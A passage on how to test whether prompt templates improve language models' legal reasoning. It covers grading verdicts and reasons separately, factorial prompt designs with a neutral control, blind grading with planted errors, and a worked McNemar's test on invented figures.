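A template that tells a model to reject each wrong option with a reason could make the model better at spotting implausible options. Researchers could check for this by running the template and the plain prompt on the options alone. If the template improves accuracy as much there as on the full questions, the improvement probably has little to do with applying law to facts.

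### Grading the verdict and the reason separately

Ku developed a way to grade a model's reasons as well as its judgments on LSAT questions. The official explanations state whether each of a question's five options is right and why. In the first pass, the model's reasoning earns a point for each option it judges correctly. In the second, it earns another point for each of those options if its reason matches the official one. Ku rescaled the maximum score of 10 points to 1.

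The average score was 0.89 for reasoning that led to a correct final answer and 0.47 for reasoning that led to a wrong one. The scoring method creates much of this gap. A model that picks the wrong option has normally misjudged both that option and the right one. It loses two of the ten points for each, so it can't score more than 0.6. An average of 0.47 is fairly high given that maximum, and the model's reasons for the other three options may have been nearly as good as the reasons that led to correct answers.

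The 0.89 score also obscures some weak reasoning. If a model judged all five options correctly, a score of 0.89 would mean about four of its five reasons matched. Reporting the two passes separately would show how often the model gave a wrong reason for a correct verdict.

The same method works for legal elements. In Mara's case, the grader would first check the two findings, that the list was late and that she gave a written address, and then the reasons for each. An answer that called the list late because section 12 allows 14 days would get the point for the finding but not for the reason.

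*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) also scores soundness separately from correctness, using questions on civil procedure. Giving models a list of common error types as feedback improved their performance only slightly.

Partial credit can hide a serious omission. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 413 open-ended questions about US law and counted an answer as correct only if it met every criterion and its sources checked out. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available partial credit but got 42.9% of the questions fully right. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every criterion and failed only because of a bad source. A measure such as IRAC Recall, which ignores false additions, would miss most of those failures. A test of a template should therefore report how many answers are fully sound as well as the average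 score.

### Eight prompts and a control

To find out which part of a template helps, researchers can switch each part on and off. Three parts give $2^3=8$ prompts, an arrangement called a *factorial design*:

| | Question only | Plus task definition | Plus supplied law | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning steps | Plain prompt | Task | Law | Task and law |
| With reasoning steps | Steps | Task and steps | Law and steps | Full template |

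For Mara's case, the task definition might be "Advise the tenant on whether the landlord must repay the $400." The supplied law would be section 12, and the steps might be to check the deadline, check the exception and then conclude.

Each column compares two prompts that differ only in the steps. If $d$ is the gain from the steps in each column, their average effect is

$$E_{steps}=\frac{d_{question}+d_{task}+d_{law}+d_{both}}{4}$$

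The same calculation works for the other two parts. Studies should report the four gains as well as the average, because the average can hide an important difference. If steps add 6 points when the law is in the prompt and nothing when it isn't, the average gain is 3 points, which describes neither situation.

Eight prompts also allow 28 pairwise comparisons. Even if the prompts did not really differ, one or two comparisons would probably look significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers should therefore choose the main comparison before they see any results.

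A ninth prompt is needed as a control for headings and length. It would include the same task definition and law as the full template, but replace the legal steps with neutral instructions of equal length:

> Write your answer under four headings: Background, Discussion, Further Discussion and Summary. Use complete sentences and develop each section fully.

The control's answers should also be about as long as the template's, because extra writing gives a model more room to reason. If the template beats the control, its legal guidance probably matters. If the two do equally well and both beat the prompt with only the task and the law, the headings or the extra writing are enough to explain the gain.

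If the prompt supplies the law, the test needs a separate control for that, such as the non-governing sections that Mahadi and colleagues used. The model version, reasoning setting, tools and number of attempts should stay the same throughout. Otherwise, a gain from retrying weak answers could be credited to the template, as may have happened in the Yunnan experiment.

### Blind grading and planted errors

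Before grading, a program should remove headings, bold type and list formatting from every answer and put the text into ordinary paragraphs. It shouldn't rewrite the sentences, because a model asked to tidy an answer might also correct its legal errors. The graders then see the answers in random order without knowing which prompt produced them.

Even with the formatting stripped, an answer that states a rule, applies it and concludes will still sound like IRAC, so graders may recognize which prompt produced it. The researchers can test this by asking the graders to guess the prompt behind each answer. If they do much better than chance, the grading wasn't blind. Other graders could score the original, formatted versions, and the difference between the two sets of scores would show how much the formatting affects grading.

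Each legal claim also needs checking against its source. When a grader quotes a passage from an answer to justify points, Nagl distinguishes three questions: whether the passage is really in the answer, whether it means what the grader says, and whether it deserves the points. A program can settle only the first. Legal sources need similar care, because Section 12 may exist but not support the claim, or the cited version may not have been in force when Mara moved out.

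The graders themselves should have to pass a test with known errors. Nagl recommends editing a real answer and deciding in advance how its score may change. Applied to Mara's case, the edits could include these:

| Change to a sound answer | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Add a paragraph about why deposits matter | It shouldn't rise |
| Make the tone more confident without changing any claim | It should stay the same |
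| Change the deadline from 30 days to 14 | It should fall, although the verdict is still right |
| Delete the sentence that says a text message counts as writing | It should fall |
| Add an invented court decision | It shouldn't rise, and the grader should flag the citation |

These edits also measure how reliably graders catch particular mistakes. If graders catch only half the false deadlines, the true number of unsound answers is likely well above what they report. The false 1:1 ratio that impressed an expert in the *Liebeck* case would make a good planted error.

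Measuring consistency requires repeated runs. A team could take 100 problems, write each in four equivalent ways, and run every version five times with the template and five times with the control. This would produce 4,000 answers, but a program can compare the verdicts. Asking about some elements in separate calls would also reveal the leniency that Liao and colleagues found with long lists of rules.

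The team should report authority swaps that should change the verdict separately from those that shouldn't. *Cited but Not Consulted* gave raw rates that did not separate them. A template makes the model's verdict depend more on the law if it produces more of the required changes without producing more unnecessary ones.

### An invented result with 400 problems

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a team gives a model 400 problems, each with one right verdict. The plain prompt gets 260 right and the full template gets 280. The template corrects 50 wrong verdicts and spoils 30 right ones:

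| | Template right | Template wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt right | 230 | 30 |
| Plain prompt wrong | 50 | 90 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 80 problems on which the prompts disagree. If the template made no difference, we would expect about 40 changes in each direction. With $b$ improvements and $c$ losses, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(50-30)^2}{80}=5.0$$

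This gives a p-value of about 0.025, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.5% of the time if the template had no effect. The gain is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 9.4.

Lawyers then check every analysis. With the plain prompt, 208 answers are both correct and fully sound, compared with 210 with the template. A separate group of graders scores the original, formatted answers from 1 to 5, and the average rises from 3.4 to 4.1. Each measure alone would suggest a different conclusion:

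| Measure | Plain prompt | Template | Conclusion from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 260 | 280 | The template brings a modest improvement |
| Correct and fully sound answers | 208 | 210 | There is no clear improvement in legal analysis |
| Correct verdicts with unsound analysis | 52 | 70 | More right answers now rest on bad reasons |
| Graders' average score | 3.4 | 4.1 | The template is a great success |

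The 20 extra correct verdicts are useful to those who only need verdicts, such as an office that sorts claims before a lawyer reviews them. But a lawyer who wants to put the analysis in a brief gains almost nothing, and judging by the higher scores, readers may trust the analysis more.

A template can increase the number of correct verdicts without improving the reasoning. If most of the 400 landlords must repay, a template that makes the model answer "must repay" more often will raise accuracy. The team could check for this by reporting the results separately for cases where the landlord must repay and cases where he may keep the money.

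The two extra sound answers don't prove that the template has no effect on soundness. If it made 24 answers sound and 22 unsound, the gain would be 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.8 to +3.8. That result would be inconclusive by Ku's 2-point standard for equivalence.

The control could change the interpretation again. Suppose the neutral headings produce 277 correct verdicts, 209 sound answers and an average score of 4.0. Nearly all the improvement in verdicts and scores would then occur without legal guidance, and the team could replace its template with the four neutral headings with little loss.

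### When lawyers disagree about the answer

The invented example assumes that every problem has one right verdict. Drozdov and colleagues also assume this, and accept that it leaves out strategy, negotiation and judgment under uncertainty. If section 12 didn't define "writing", competent lawyers could disagree about Mara's text message, and grading their answers would measure agreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

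Under German examination law, a grader may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, though a weak argument for it can still earn fewer points. A template test could likewise give credit for recognising the dispute, presenting the best argument on each side and reaching a conclusion that follows. An answer that ignored the dispute would lose points whichever side it chose.

The grader also needs to avoid counting one mistake twice. Suppose a model wrongly decides that Mara's text message isn't writing, then concludes that the landlord may keep the $400. The second step follows from the first, so only the first is a new error. Without this rule, a template that makes the model write out more steps could lose more points for the same mistake.

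Model judges may be particularly poor at recognising minority views. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners disagreed about an unclear grading rule. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the defensible minority view. A panel of models could therefore agree almost perfectly and still mark a reasonable answer as wrong.

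For disputed questions, the share of runs that favour each side is also worth reporting. If a template shifts a model's verdicts from an even split to 95% for the landlord, it has made them more consistent, but it may also have hidden real uncertainty that the client should know about.

### The cost, and a smaller test

Good legal problems are expensive to write. Drozdov and colleagues report about four attorney-hours for each question, including the answer and the rubric. At that rate, 400 problems would take 1,600 hours. Yang and colleagues valued attorneys' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on who supplied it, so the problems would cost between $200,000 and $1.6 million, not including grading.

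Published exam questions are much cheaper, but the model may have seen them in training. Changing the facts in a question helps, provided a lawyer confirms the new answer.

A model judge can reduce the cost of grading. On 341 rubric items, the judge that Drozdov and colleagues chose agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority's grades are more consistent than one person's. Lawyers should still grade a random sample of answers from every prompt, since the judge may make more errors with one prompt than another. The judge's version should also stay fixed. Nagl cites a study in which updates to a judge shifted its scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

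A test with 400 problems can miss a real gain. If a template raises accuracy by 5 points and changes a fifth of the verdicts, as in the invented example, the test would find a significant gain only about 60% of the time. With 100 problems, the chance falls to about 20%. Reaching 80% would take roughly 625 problems.

A small law firm or research group could still learn something from 100 problems. It could use only three of the eight prompts, those with the law alone, the law with legal steps, and the law with neutral headings. Two lawyers could then each grade the stripped answers from the last two prompts. At ten minutes per answer, the 200 answers would take each lawyer about 33 hours, plus a few hours for answers with planted errors.

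Such a test could detect only a large effect on verdicts. If the legal steps changed 20 of the 100 verdicts, at least 15 would have to be improvements for the result to be significant. The team would learn more by reading those 20 pairs of answers closely. If most of the improvements came from one step, such as checking for an exception, the team could confirm this by removing that step from the prompt and rerunning the test.
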